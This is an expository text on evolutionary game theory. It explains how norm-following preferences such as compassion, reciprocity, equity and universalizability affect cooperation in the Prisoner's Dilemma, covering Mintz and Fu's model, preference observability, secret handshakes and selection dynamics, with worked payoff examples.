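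Mintz writes that any level of cooperation can be optimal for a population. But the formula shows that the best level in a Prisoner's Dilemma is always above one half. Meetings between a cooperator and a defector are most common when everyone cooperates half the time, and because R exceeds P, the population does better by cooperating slightly more than that.

Full cooperation can be best for everyone even in games where compassion makes some players do the opposite of their partner. In Alger and Weibull's game with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, S+T is 10, more than R+P (8) but less than 2R (12). The population does best if everyone cooperates, but players with a compassion weight between 0.2 and 0.4 would defect against cooperators.

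Players who follow universalizability no longer choose only between the two extremes in such games. The x that maximises their utility is

x = (v(S+T−2P) − (1−v)g) / (2v(S+T−R−P)),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. In the game with R = 0.2 and P = 0.1, it gives these probabilities of cooperating:

| Norm weight | Against a full defector | Against a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
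| 0.2 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% |

No player cooperates more than 57% of the time, because a higher rate would give a lower payoff if everyone adopted it. At every weight on the norm between about 0.11 and 1, the player cooperates more with a defector than with a cooperator, since cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 0.1 against a defector and by 0.8 against a cooperator. Even a player who cares only about the norm expects to earn 0.54 against a cooperator, who expects 0.11. A fully compassionate player would cooperate, and both would earn 0.2.

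Two players who both follow universalizability do much better together. Suppose both have a weight of 0.5 and start with defection as their default, and each player's latest choice becomes their new default. They cooperate 50% of the time at their first meeting, 25% at the second and 37.5% at the third, eventually settling at one third. Each player's expected payoff is then about 0.29 per meeting, which is more than each of two full cooperators gets.

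If S+T lies between R+P and 2R, the probability that a player cooperates rises gradually with the norm weight v until the player cooperates fully. In the game with T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the probability of cooperating with a full defector rises from 0 at v = 0.25 to 1 at v = 0.5. With a full cooperator, it rises from 0 at v = 0.4 to 1 at v = 2/3.

### Reciprocity

A player who follows the reciprocity norm might be expected to match the partner. In fact, unless the player cares about nothing but the norm, they cooperate less than any partner whose default is above 0. The reciprocity score exp(−(x−y)²) is highest at x = y, and the curve is flat at that point. Cooperating slightly less than the partner therefore costs almost nothing in norm score, but it raises the player's payoff straight away. The player keeps reducing x until the two effects balance, which happens when

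2(y−x)·exp(−(y−x)²) = g(1−v)/v.

Against a full cooperator in the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, the left side of the equation must equal 0.3 for a player with v = 0.5. This gives a gap of about 0.15, which accounts for the 85% cooperation in the previous section. The probability of cooperating rises to 0.95 at v = 0.75 and 0.98 at v = 0.9. When v is low, the equation either has no solution or has one that gives a lower utility than full defection, so the player always defects until v reaches about 0.27, where the probability of cooperating jumps to 0.43.

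The shortfall is small in a single meeting but accumulates if each player's latest choice becomes their new default. Two players with v = 0.5 who both start as full cooperators cooperate with probabilities 0.85, 0.67, 0.46, 0.21 and 0 at successive meetings. Each time, the partner has become a little less cooperative, which increases the loss from cooperating. With v = 0.9 the decline takes about 40 meetings, but it still ends in defection. Two compassionate players with weights above 0.3 who start as full cooperators continue to cooperate indefinitely.

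The decline depends on the shape of the function. If the reciprocity score were −|x−y|, which has a sharp point at x = y, each step away from the partner's strategy would lower the score in proportion to its size, and the player would match the partner exactly if v were above g/(1+g). This threshold is 0.23 against a full cooperator and rises towards 0.375 for partners who rarely cooperate. Two full cooperators with weights above 0.23 would never begin to defect.

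Neither version makes anyone cooperate more than their partner does, because that would lower both their payoff and their norm score. A reciprocity player therefore defects against a full defector, however much weight they give the norm, whereas compassion and universalizability both make some players cooperate with defectors. Mintz also notes that reciprocity usually means responding to what the other player did earlier, which doesn't directly apply to a game played only once. In this model, the player instead matches a visible default.

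### Equity

Equity is the reciprocity function with the gap between strategies multiplied by T−S, because the difference between the two players' payoffs simplifies. When both players cooperate or both defect, they earn the same, so the terms with R and P cancel. What remains is

p(x,y) − p(y,x) = S·x(1−y) + T·(1−x)y − S·y(1−x) − T·(1−y)x = (S−T)(x−y).

The equity score is therefore exp(−(S−T)²(x−y)²). Two players have equal expected payoffs exactly when they cooperate with the same probability, so a player who wants equal payoffs also wants to match their partner's probability. The same holds in every symmetric two-action game where S and T differ, because the calculation does not depend on the order of the four payoffs.

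If T−S is larger than 1, equity is the stricter of the two norms. In the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a player with v = 0.8 who meets a full cooperator cooperates 73% of the time under reciprocity and 98% under equity. The change from defection to cooperation is also more abrupt under equity. A reciprocity player defects until v reaches about 0.71 and then jumps to cooperating 43% of the time, while an equity player defects until v reaches about 0.66 and then jumps to 97%.

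Even so, the equity player's score is flat where the strategies match, as it is for reciprocity, so the equity player also cooperates slightly less than the partner. Multiplying the payoff difference in the formula by a larger number would describe fairness even more strictly, but it would shrink the gap without closing it.

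## Choosing by norms while payoff decides who spreads

In what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, each player carries a preference, such as a norm weight, that guides their choice. The two players' choices determine their payoffs, and preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common in the next generation. Selection therefore acts on choices only through the preferences behind them, whereas in the replicator equation it acts on choices directly.

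Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, link the approach to Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that a player can gain from a commitment that others know about. Robert Frank's 1987 paper on whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience applied the idea to emotions, which can benefit the people who have them if others can recognise them. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a formal method, using a game in which players know each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity is evolutionarily stable. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, studied people who retaliate even though retaliating cannot undo the harm. Being willing to retaliate can benefit them, because a partner who knows about it has a reason not to do the harm.

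Most of these models assume that players learn how to act much faster than preferences spread, so two players reach a Nash equilibrium in terms of their own utilities before payoffs count towards reproduction. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, show that players will reach this equilibrium if each keeps choosing the best reply to the partner's last action and each reply changes by less than the partner's action did. Conditional cooperators don't meet this condition, because their reply jumps from defection to cooperation. If Ann and Ben kept meeting and always took their latest choices as their new defaults, they would swap roles forever.

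### Hidden preferences

Whether a costly motive can last depends mainly on observability, which is how well players know each other's preferences before they act. Early models covered only a few preferences in particular games and assumed that players could see each other's preferences. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) reports that the economist Larry Samuelson called this approach incomplete for those reasons. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya removed both restrictions in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a game and asked which outcomes are stable, meaning that no small group of mutants with a different preference can earn more than the residents.

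When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the payoff game. If the residents play anything else, some other action earns more against them, and a mutant who prefers that action will take it. The residents cannot tell the mutant from one of their own, so they treat it the same way and it earns more than they do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection passes this test. If everyone has a compassion weight of 0.7 in the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, everyone cooperates and earns 0.7. A payoff maximiser who meets these cooperators earns 1 and has 1.35 times their fitness at β = 1. As payoff maximisers spread, their payoff lead grows from 0.3 to 0.6.

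The theorem restricts only behaviour, however, and a preference that never affects behaviour does not change a player's payoff. A player with a compassion weight of 0.4 who expects everyone to defect will also defect, and earns as much as a payoff maximiser. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) calls such types "behavioural alikes". Selection cannot remove them, so their share can rise or fall by chance.

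In a small population, payoff maximisers can be vulnerable even when preferences are hidden. A single mutant is a noticeable share of everyone's possible partners, and in many games the residents change their strategy in response. Payoff maximisers in a Prisoner's Dilemma do not change theirs, since they defect whatever they expect others to do.

### Visible preferences

If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. In the game above, the efficient strategy is cooperation, so a population of defectors is no longer stable.

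The mutants that defeat it use what the economist Arthur Robson, in 1990, called a secret handshake. They are indifferent between all outcomes, so they are willing to play any strategy. They defect against residents and cooperate with each other. When they make up 1% of the population, the residents earn 0.6 on average and the mutants earn 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.601. This lead of 0.001 grows in proportion to the mutants' share of the population.

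These mutants can end defection, but they cannot protect cooperation, because a player who is indifferent between all outcomes may cooperate with a defector. Conditional cooperators do better, but mutants can still exploit them. Residents with a compassion weight of 0.4 accept any partner who cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so a mutant who cooperates 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79 from them, more than the 0.7 residents earn from each other. With a higher weight, residents would tolerate more defection.

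To resist invasion, the residents must defect against anyone who is not certain to cooperate. A compassion weight of exactly 0.3 makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a full cooperator, and strictly prefer to defect against anyone else. If all residents have this weight and cooperate with each other, no mutant can earn more than 0.7 from them, so cooperation is stable. But stability requires that exact weight, and residents who always cooperate with each other despite being indifferent.

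Some Prisoner's Dilemmas have no stable outcome when everyone in the population has the same visible preference. In the game with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the efficient strategy is to cooperate with probability 4/7. Players will randomise like this only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when their partner does the same. A mutant can then make residents cooperate fully by cooperating slightly more or slightly less than 4/7 of the time, depending on the residents' preference. The mutant earns about 0.54, compared with 0.33 for the residents. Residents who are indifferent whatever their partner does are even easier to exploit. The efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and the secret handshake destabilises every inefficient outcome.

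The efficiency result also depends on random pairing. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when players can choose their partners, selfish preferences and efficient preferences can each fail to prevail.

### Partly visible preferences

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also considered players who see the partner's preference only some of the time. Among outcomes in which nobody randomises, a stable outcome must still be efficient if players nearly always see each other's preferences, and it must still be a Nash equilibrium if they hardly ever do. But an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if there is any chance, however small, of seeing them.

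Defection is such an equilibrium in some Prisoner's Dilemmas but not others. Suppose each player sees the partner's preference with probability x, independently of whether the partner sees theirs. A handshake mutant cooperates when it sees that its partner is also one, and otherwise defects. When two mutants meet, each therefore cooperates with probability x and earns p(x,x), the average payoff in a population where everyone cooperates with that probability.

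In the donation game, mutants who recognise each other with probability x earn (b−c)x from each other. This is more than the defectors' payoff of 0 for any positive x, so even a 1% chance of recognition is enough for the mutants to invade. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, mutants who recognise each other half the time earn only 0.575 from each other, less than the 0.6 that defectors earn, because they often cooperate with a partner who fails to recognise them. They do better than the defectors only if x is above two thirds.

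Cooperation, however, needs perfect visibility. Players with compassion weights of exactly 0.3 cooperate only if they are certain that their partner will. Once a few defectors enter the population, a player who cannot see the partner's preference loses that certainty and defects. Players with higher weights can tolerate this doubt, but a mutant who cooperates slightly less than they do can exploit them. In this game, if x is above two thirds but below 1, neither full cooperation nor full defection is stable. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to the tension between efficiency, which visible preferences require, and Nash equilibrium, which hidden preferences require.

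### Visible spite

Visible preferences do not always favour kindness, as an example of Alger's shows. Two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first earns

w(x,y) = (10 − y/2)x − x².

When two people fish the same waters, the more one fishes, the less the other gets from each unit of effort. Two payoff maximisers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose a spiteful mutant, whose utility is their own payoff minus half of their partner's, replaces one of them. If both know each other's preferences, the mutant puts in about 4.52, and the payoff maximiser cuts their effort to about 3.87 because fishing has become less rewarding. The mutant earns about 16.02 and the partner only 14.98. While spite is rare, nearly everyone's partner is a payoff maximiser, so mutants earn about 16.02 while most residents earn 16, and spite spreads.

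Heifetz and colleagues explain results like this by separating two effects of a preference. The direct effect comes from the player's own change of action. Here it is a loss, since the mutant would earn only 15.73 if the partner's effort stayed at 4. The indirect effect comes from the partner's reaction, which adds about 0.29 and more than makes up for the loss. When a player's motives differ only slightly from payoff maximisation, the direct loss is negligible because payoff hardly changes near its maximum, but the gain from the partner's reaction can be larger. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that in almost every game, some departure from payoff maximisation raises a player's payoff.

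Spite of this strength cannot take over the whole population. Two spiteful players earn 14.81 each, less than a payoff maximiser earns with a spiteful partner, so the two types coexist when about 13% of the population is spiteful. Once everyone has a milder form of spite, with a weight of −0.2 on the partner's payoff, players with any other weight do worse. Everyone then earns about 15.6 instead of 16.

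Whether spite or altruism is stable depends on how one person's effort affects the return on the other's. If we replace −y/2 with +y/2 in the formula, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, and the stable weight becomes +1/3. A player known to be generous now encourages the partner to work harder. Everyone earns 46.9, compared with 44.4 in a population of payoff maximisers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding effect is R+P−S−T, which is how much less payoff a player loses by cooperating when the partner cooperates than when the partner defects. It also determines whether compassion can produce conditional cooperators. When it is negative, showing that one is kind can backfire, because players with intermediate compassion weights then defect against cooperators.

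The parallel is only partial, because Alger's result applies to games in which players can adjust their effort by small amounts. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, compassion changes nothing until its weight passes 0.3. The player then switches to full cooperation with a cooperator, which lowers the player's own payoff by 0.3. The direct loss is therefore either zero or substantial, and only a large change in the partner's behaviour can make up for it.

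Alger's stable weight of −0.2 is also inefficient, since two people who each put in an effort of 10/3 would earn 16.7. It is stable only because the model allows no preferences other than a weight on the partner's payoff. A handshake mutant, one that fishes like the residents when paired with them but puts in 10/3 with its own kind, would do better.

### What partners see in Mintz and Fu's model

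In Mintz and Fu's model, partners can see the default strategy but not the norm weight. How much they can infer from the default depends on how it changes over time.

Suppose each player's latest choice becomes their new default. After one meeting, a payoff maximiser will have a default of 0, whatever it was before, and a player with a compassion weight above 0.6 will have a default of 1. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, a partner who has already played and has a default of 1 is therefore not a payoff maximiser. A default of 0 is less informative, because conditional cooperators can have it too.

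If defaults are fixed for life, a payoff maximiser with a default of 1 looks like a cooperator. In a population of conditional cooperators who also have a default of 1, the payoff maximiser earns 1 in every meeting while the others earn 0.7, as in the theorem for hidden preferences. If the default follows behaviour instead, the payoff maximiser earns 1 in the first meeting but only 0.6 afterwards. The default therefore protects norm-following from payoff maximisers only to the extent that it reflects what players do.

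The theorems of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya do not apply directly to this model, because Mintz and Fu's players need not reach an equilibrium. When Ann cooperates and Ben defects, Ben is responding to a default that Ann has just abandoned. If he knew she was cooperating, he would get higher utility by cooperating too.

### Players who ignore each other's motives

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) criticise the indirect evolutionary approach for assuming that players always reach an equilibrium, and many of its models for allowing only a narrow range of preferences. They object to the equilibrium assumption because a player who always gives the best reply to the partner's motives is open to exploitation, and could avoid it by committing to a fixed action.

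In the lake example, suppose that every resident puts in an effort of 4, whoever their partner is. A spiteful mutant then maximises its own utility by putting in 4.5, which earns it a payoff of 15.75. The residents earn 16 from each other, so spite no longer spreads. Spite had an advantage only because payoff maximisers reduced their effort in response to it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let fixed actions compete with preferences in a class of games that includes this one. A population that always plays the equilibrium action of the payoff game can last, and so can one with the spiteful or altruistic weight that was stable before. But neither is stable in the strict sense, because types that behave the same way can drift in. Payoff maximisers can enter the first population, and players who always repeat the residents' usual action can enter the second.

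Working out the best reply to every partner also takes more effort than repeating a fixed action. DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small amount from the payoff of anyone who works out best replies. However small that amount is, only the fixed equilibrium action is then stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent is to defect without considering who the partner is.

The result changes when people play several different games. A player with fixed actions must learn a separate action for each game or use one that fits none of them perfectly, while a player with a preference can apply the same weight on the partner's payoff in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players facing two versions of the lake game, which differed in how one player's effort affected the other's return. With a large enough penalty for each separate action and a strong enough effect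 in at least one version, the population settled on a nonzero weight. The sign of the weight depended on the strength of the effect and how often players faced each version. When effort did a lot of harm in one version and a little good in the other, the weight was negative even if the harmful version made up only about a tenth of the games. If the two versions were nearly identical, a single fixed action won.

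The simulations set a penalty of 0.001 or 0.002 for each separate action or weight, but only 0.00001 for working out best replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They argue that people develop the ability to reason once, whereas they have to learn a new rule for every kind of situation and recognise when to use it. Their argument is plausible, but they have no measurements to support the size of either penalty.

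They also use complexity costs against the secret handshake. A mutant that treats its own kind differently needs a more complicated rule than a player who always does the same thing, so it earns less while it is rare. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, however, the mutants' advantage is 0.1 times their share of the population, so a cost of 0.001 outweighs it only while they make up less than 1%. In a small population, chance can easily raise their share above that.

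### Learning to cooperate with a selfish partner

A player's motive can also influence a partner who doesn't know it, if the two play repeatedly and learn from the results. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players whose strategies set a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Occasionally, a player considers a slightly different strategy and adopts it if it would do better by that player's own standard.

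Selfish learners judge a strategy by their own payoff. Fair-minded learners sometimes try to raise the pair's total payoff and sometimes try to reduce the difference between the two payoffs, doing the latter more often when the difference is larger. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended up cooperating, and most of the others settled on defection. When just one of the two learners was fair-minded, most pairs cooperated.

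The simulations that start with both players defecting show why. Since their payoffs are equal, the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first, but its concern for equality stops the partner from exploiting it for long. It becomes more likely to cooperate after the partner has done so, until cooperating is also the selfish partner's best reply. Both aims are necessary, because learners who cared only about the total ended up cooperating with a partner who defected, while those who cared only about equality tended to get equal but low payoffs.

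McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator equation, using the payoffs that players had reached after a given number of learning steps. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. With slightly more, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. After about 60 steps, fair-minded learning spread even from a small initial share and displaced selfish learning completely. Its success therefore depends heavily on the usual assumption that people learn much faster than their motives change, since a fair-minded player needs time to make up the payoff lost in the first cooperative moves.

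McAvoy and colleagues set the fair-minded learners' tolerance for inequality separately for each game, usually to maximise the learners' payoff, although a single value for all the main games gave similar results. Given enough time, fair-minded learning won in every Prisoner's Dilemma studied. It did not always win in two other types of game, where selfish pairs already tended to reach the highest total payoff but shared it unequally. Fair-minded learners divided the total more evenly, but this gave them no advantage because the replicator equation depends only on each rule's average payoff.

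## When norm-following spreads in a well-mixed population

Mintz and Fu analyse compassion by following the four types of player that the thresholds c₁ and c₀ create: defectors (D), cooperators (C), and conditional cooperators whose default is to cooperate (K₁) or to defect (K₀). These are the payoffs to the type in each row:

| | C | K₁ | K₀ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | R | R | R | S |
| **K₁** | R | R | T | P |
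| **K₀** | R | S | P | P |
| **D** | T | P | P | P |

When K₁ meets K₀, they act like Ben and Ann, and K₁ exploits K₀. Cooperators earn R from everyone except defectors, while defectors earn T from cooperators but only P from everyone else. Conditional cooperators therefore reward cooperators without being exploited by defectors.

### From defection to cooperation by drift

Suppose everyone defects. K₀ players and defectors then both earn P, so norm weights below c₀ drift up and down by chance. At some point a mutation produces a player with a weight above c₀, who cooperates with everyone. If K₀ players make up a share k of the population and defectors the rest, the cooperator earns kR + (1−k)S. The others still earn about P, because they hardly ever meet the cooperator. The cooperator therefore does better than they do if

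k > (P−S)/(R−S).

In the game with T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0, the cooperator earns more than everyone else only if the share of K₀ players is above 86%. At 90%, the cooperator earns 0.63 and everyone else earns 0.6.

Whether drift can produce such a share depends on the game. If mutations spread norm weights evenly between 0 and 1, conditional cooperators make up, on average, (c₀−c₁)/c₀ of a defecting population. The table compares this with the share cooperators need in four games with T = 1 and S = 0. The last column concerns the opposite invasion, discussed below.

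| R | P | K₀ share needed | Average K₀ share from drift | Share of C above which defectors can invade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 86% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 44% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 22% | 50% | 88% |

In the last two games, the average share of K₀ players under drift is enough. In the first game, their share must rise well above that average by chance. This happens more easily in a small population, or when mutations are so rare that the descendants of a single conditional cooperator can replace everyone else.

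Drift can also undo cooperation. In a population of cooperators and K₁ players, everyone cooperates and earns R, so the two types can replace each other by chance. If cooperators make up a share z, a single defector earns zT + (1−z)P, which is more than R if z > (R−P)/(T−P). In the first game, cooperation is safe from defectors only while at least three quarters of the population are K₁ players.

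### Weak selection

Mintz and Fu use a general result from *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) to find which types selection favours when payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. The result gives the average share of each strategy over a very long time. If mutants are equally likely to be of any type, each of the four types would have an average share of 25% without selection, so selection favours a type if its average share is above 25%.

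When mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform, and what matters is how easily each type replaces the others. If a(k,i) is the payoff to type k against type i, the comparison between k and i depends on

a(k,k) + a(k,i) − a(i,k) − a(i,i).

This is positive if one k player is more likely to take over a population of i players than the reverse. Selection favours k if the sum over all its rivals is positive. For cooperators, the matrix gives:

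- against K₁: R + R − R − R = 0
- against K₀: R + R − R − P = R − P
- against D: R + S − T − P, which is always negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Adding these up shows that selection favours cooperators if S + 2R > T + 2P, that is, if their advantage over K₀ players outweighs their disadvantage against defectors.

When mutations are frequent, all four types are always present in nearly equal numbers, so each type's payoff is close to the average of its row. Cooperators earn (3R+S)/4, which is above the average of the whole matrix if S + 3R > T + 3P. In other words, R − P must be more than a third of T − S, compared with more than half when mutations are rare.

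| Game | Rare mutations: S+2R against T+2P | Frequent mutations: S+3R against T+3P |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, P = 0.6, R = 0.7, T = 1 | 1.4 < 2.2, not favoured | 2.1 < 2.8, not favoured |
| S = −0.2, P = 0, R = 1, T = 1.1 | 1.8 > 1.1, favoured | 2.8 > 1.1, favoured |

Some games pass only the second test. For example, with S = 0, P = 0.5, R = 0.9 and T = 1, selection favours cooperators in a Fisher process only if more than one mutation occurs per generation on average.

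Selection always favours K₁ players, who do well against both cooperators and K₀ players, and never favours K₀ players. It favours defectors exactly when it doesn't favour cooperators, and K₁ players are always more common than defectors. But the differences between the types' shares are tiny. In the first game, with rare mutations and a selection strength of 0.001 in a population of 100, the shares are about 25.4% for K₁, 25.3% for defectors, 24.8% for cooperators and 24.6% for K₀.

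Antal and colleagues also studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. When mutations were rare, the share of players who always cooperated never rose above a third, the share expected without selection. These players had no advantage over tit-for-tat and lost to defectors. In Mintz and Fu's model, cooperators can do better because they can replace K₀ players, who defect against each other but cooperate with cooperators.

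The assumption that mutants are equally likely to be of any type doesn't fit the model well. Mintz and Fu note that a defector is more likely to mutate into a conditional cooperator than into a cooperator, because this takes a smaller change in norm weight. The thresholds also divide the range of weights unequally. Antal and colleagues show how to include unequal chances if they are the same for every parent. If mutants' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of the conditional cooperators start with each default, mutation alone would produce 40% cooperators in the first game and 85% in the second. Selection still lowers the share of cooperators in the first game and raises it slightly in the second, but most of the cooperation in the second game now comes from mutation. This calculation does not cover mutations that change a parent's weight by only a small amount.

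### Rare mutations and stronger selection

If mutations are rare enough, the model can be analysed at any strength of selection. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the population then spends almost all its time in uniform states, where everyone is of the same type. The share of time it spends in each depends only on the probabilities of moving from one uniform state to another. Each of these is the probability that a particular mutant appears, multiplied by the probability that it takes over. Together they define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

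How rare mutations must be depends on the population size, N. According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012), a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is sufficient, which is about one mutation in 460 births when N = 100. If the game makes two strategies coexist, the rate must be far lower.

The probability that one mutant takes over a population of N is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitness of mutants and residents when there are i mutants. The product runs from i = 1 to j, and the sum from j = 1 to N−1. If both types always have the same fitness, every ratio is 1 and the result is 1/N. If the residents are fitter, the ratios exceed 1, their products grow quickly, and the probability becomes very small. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived a simple version of this formula for any strength of selection.

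With conditional cooperators, the population can leave defection in two steps:

- A population of defectors can become K₀ by drift. A conditional mutant has a 1/N chance of taking over, because everyone defects either way.
- Cooperators can then invade. They earn R from everyone, while K₀ players earn only P from each other.
- Defectors can invade a population of cooperators directly. But if K₁ players have replaced the cooperators by drift first, defectors are at a disadvantage, since they earn P while the residents earn R from each other.

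Mintz and Fu calculated how much time the population spends in each state. They approximated two of the invasions because conditional cooperators change their defaults during them. In the game they plotted, stronger selection reduced the total time spent in the two cooperating states, C and K₁, but the time in C alone was highest at an intermediate selection strength. Across games with R = 1 and P = 0, the time in C depended almost entirely on T − S, the same difference that appears in the weak-selection conditions.

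A simplified version of the chain shows why strong selection is bad for cooperation. Suppose that new conditional cooperators take on the residents' default and that mutants are equally likely to be of either of the two other kinds. For a population of 100, this is the share of time in which everyone cooperates:

| Selection strength β | R = 0.7, P = 0.6, T = 1, S = 0 | R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1, S = −0.2 |
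|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 55% |
| 1 | 6% | 15% |
| Very strong | 2% | 2% |

Stronger selection helps defectors replace cooperators and helps cooperators replace K₀ players, but it cannot speed up the drift from D to K₀. When selection is very strong, the first defector to appear takes over a population of cooperators, but a population of defectors still needs about 100 conditional mutants before one takes over. Even so, without conditional cooperators, the first game would have only about 1% cooperation at β = 0.1.

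The second game has slightly more cooperation under moderate selection than under none, but much less as selection strengthens further. Weak selection favours cooperators over defectors, yet at β = 1 the simplified chain spends 84% of its time in defection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) shows that such reversals are common. In randomly generated games with three strategies, stronger selection changed the order of the strategies, from most to least common, about a quarter of the time, and it did so more often in games with more strategies.

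The chain is also sensitive to how often each mutation occurs. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies and ten players in which the population spends 6% of its time in the second strategy, but 87% if players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often. The percentages for the norm model could change similarly if some mutations between types were much rarer than others.

### Very large populations

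To remove chance altogether, Mintz and Fu let the population become infinitely large. Players meet at random, their latest choice becomes their new default, and their payoff is the number of offspring they leave. If C, K₁, K₀ and D are now the shares of the four types, the next generation is

C′ = C·[R(C + K₁ + K₀) + S·D]

K₁′ = R·[(K₁ + K₀)·C + K₁²] + S·K₀·K₁

K₀′ = P·[(K₁ + K₀)·D + K₀²] + T·K₁·K₀

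D′ = D·[T·C + P(K₁ + K₀ + D)]

Dividing these four numbers by their sum then turns them back into shares. The last term in each of the two middle equations comes from meetings like Ann and Ben's. When a K₀ player meets a K₁ player, the K₀ player cooperates, earns S and becomes K₁, while the K₁ player defects, earns T and becomes K₀.

Take the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, and start with 5% cooperators, 90% K₀ players and 5% defectors.

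- Cooperators earn 0.7 from 95% of their partners and nothing from the rest, which averages 0.665. So C′ = 0.05 × 0.665 = 0.03325.
- K₀ players who meet a cooperator earn 0.7 and become K₁. So K₁′ = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0315.
- K₀ players who meet a defector or each other earn 0.6 and stay K₀. So K₀′ = 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.513.
- Defectors earn 1 from 5% of their partners and 0.6 from the rest, which averages 0.62. So D′ = 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.031.

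The sum is 0.60875. After dividing by it, cooperators have risen from 5% to 5.5%, and defectors have risen to only 5.1%. Cooperators seem to be winning, but repeating the calculation gives a different outcome:

| Generation | C | K₁ | K₀ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 67.9% | 8.0% |
| 17 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 54.4% | 14.1% |
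| 30 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 59.1% | 34.6% |

Cooperators earn more than defectors only while (R−S)D + (T−P)C is below R−P, which here means 0.7D + 0.4C < 0.1. The left side grows as cooperators spread, because defectors have more of them to exploit, and as defectors spread, because cooperators meet them more often. By generation 10, defectors earn more. Cooperators still earn more than the population average for a few generations, so their share keeps rising until generation 17. After that they die out, leaving defectors and K₀ players, who all defect.

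A larger initial share of K₀ players would not lead to lasting full cooperation in this game. If everyone cooperates in a population with a share z of cooperators and the rest K₁, defectors can invade when z is above 25%, as in the finite population. K₀ players can invade when z is below 30%, because a K₁ player defects on meeting one, earns 1 instead of 0.7, and passes on a default of defection. Every mixture is therefore open to at least one of these invasions. In the game with R = 0.9 and P = 0.2, by contrast, mixtures with between 10% and 88% cooperators resist both.

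A small number of cooperators must also be able to reach a stable mixture. Mintz and Fu calculated the share of conditional cooperators that a small group of cooperators needs to take over. This share falls as R rises and depends less on P, and in some games no share is enough. With S = 0 and T = 1, they report that cooperators could invade from the initial level used only when R > 2P. The game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6 is far from meeting this condition, since 2P is 1.2.

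Defectors' early advantage need not last. In one of Mintz and Fu's examples, a few defectors enter a population of cooperators that includes a small number of conditional cooperators. The defectors first spread at the cooperators' expense, which also raises the share of conditional cooperators, whom defectors cannot exploit. After about 60 generations, the defectors earn less than the others and begin to die out. With slightly fewer conditional cooperators at the start, the defectors would have taken over.

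### Simulations of the four norms

Mintz and Fu also simulated finite populations using the Fisher process, without reducing the norm weights to four types. In a simulation of compassion, a population that started near the threshold moved from defection to cooperation. Over longer periods with rare mutations, the population switched back and forth between the two. Each switch was fast compared with the time spent in either state, as expected if the population must wait for drift before selection changes it quickly. Mintz notes that the plotted simulations use one randomly chosen Prisoner's Dilemma, so they show that such switches occur but not how common they are across games.

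Compassion does not lead to cooperation in games where S+T is larger than R+P. In their talk, Mintz and Fu explain that players with intermediate norm weights do the opposite of their partner in these games. These players spread among cooperators and die out among defectors, so norm weights fall over time.

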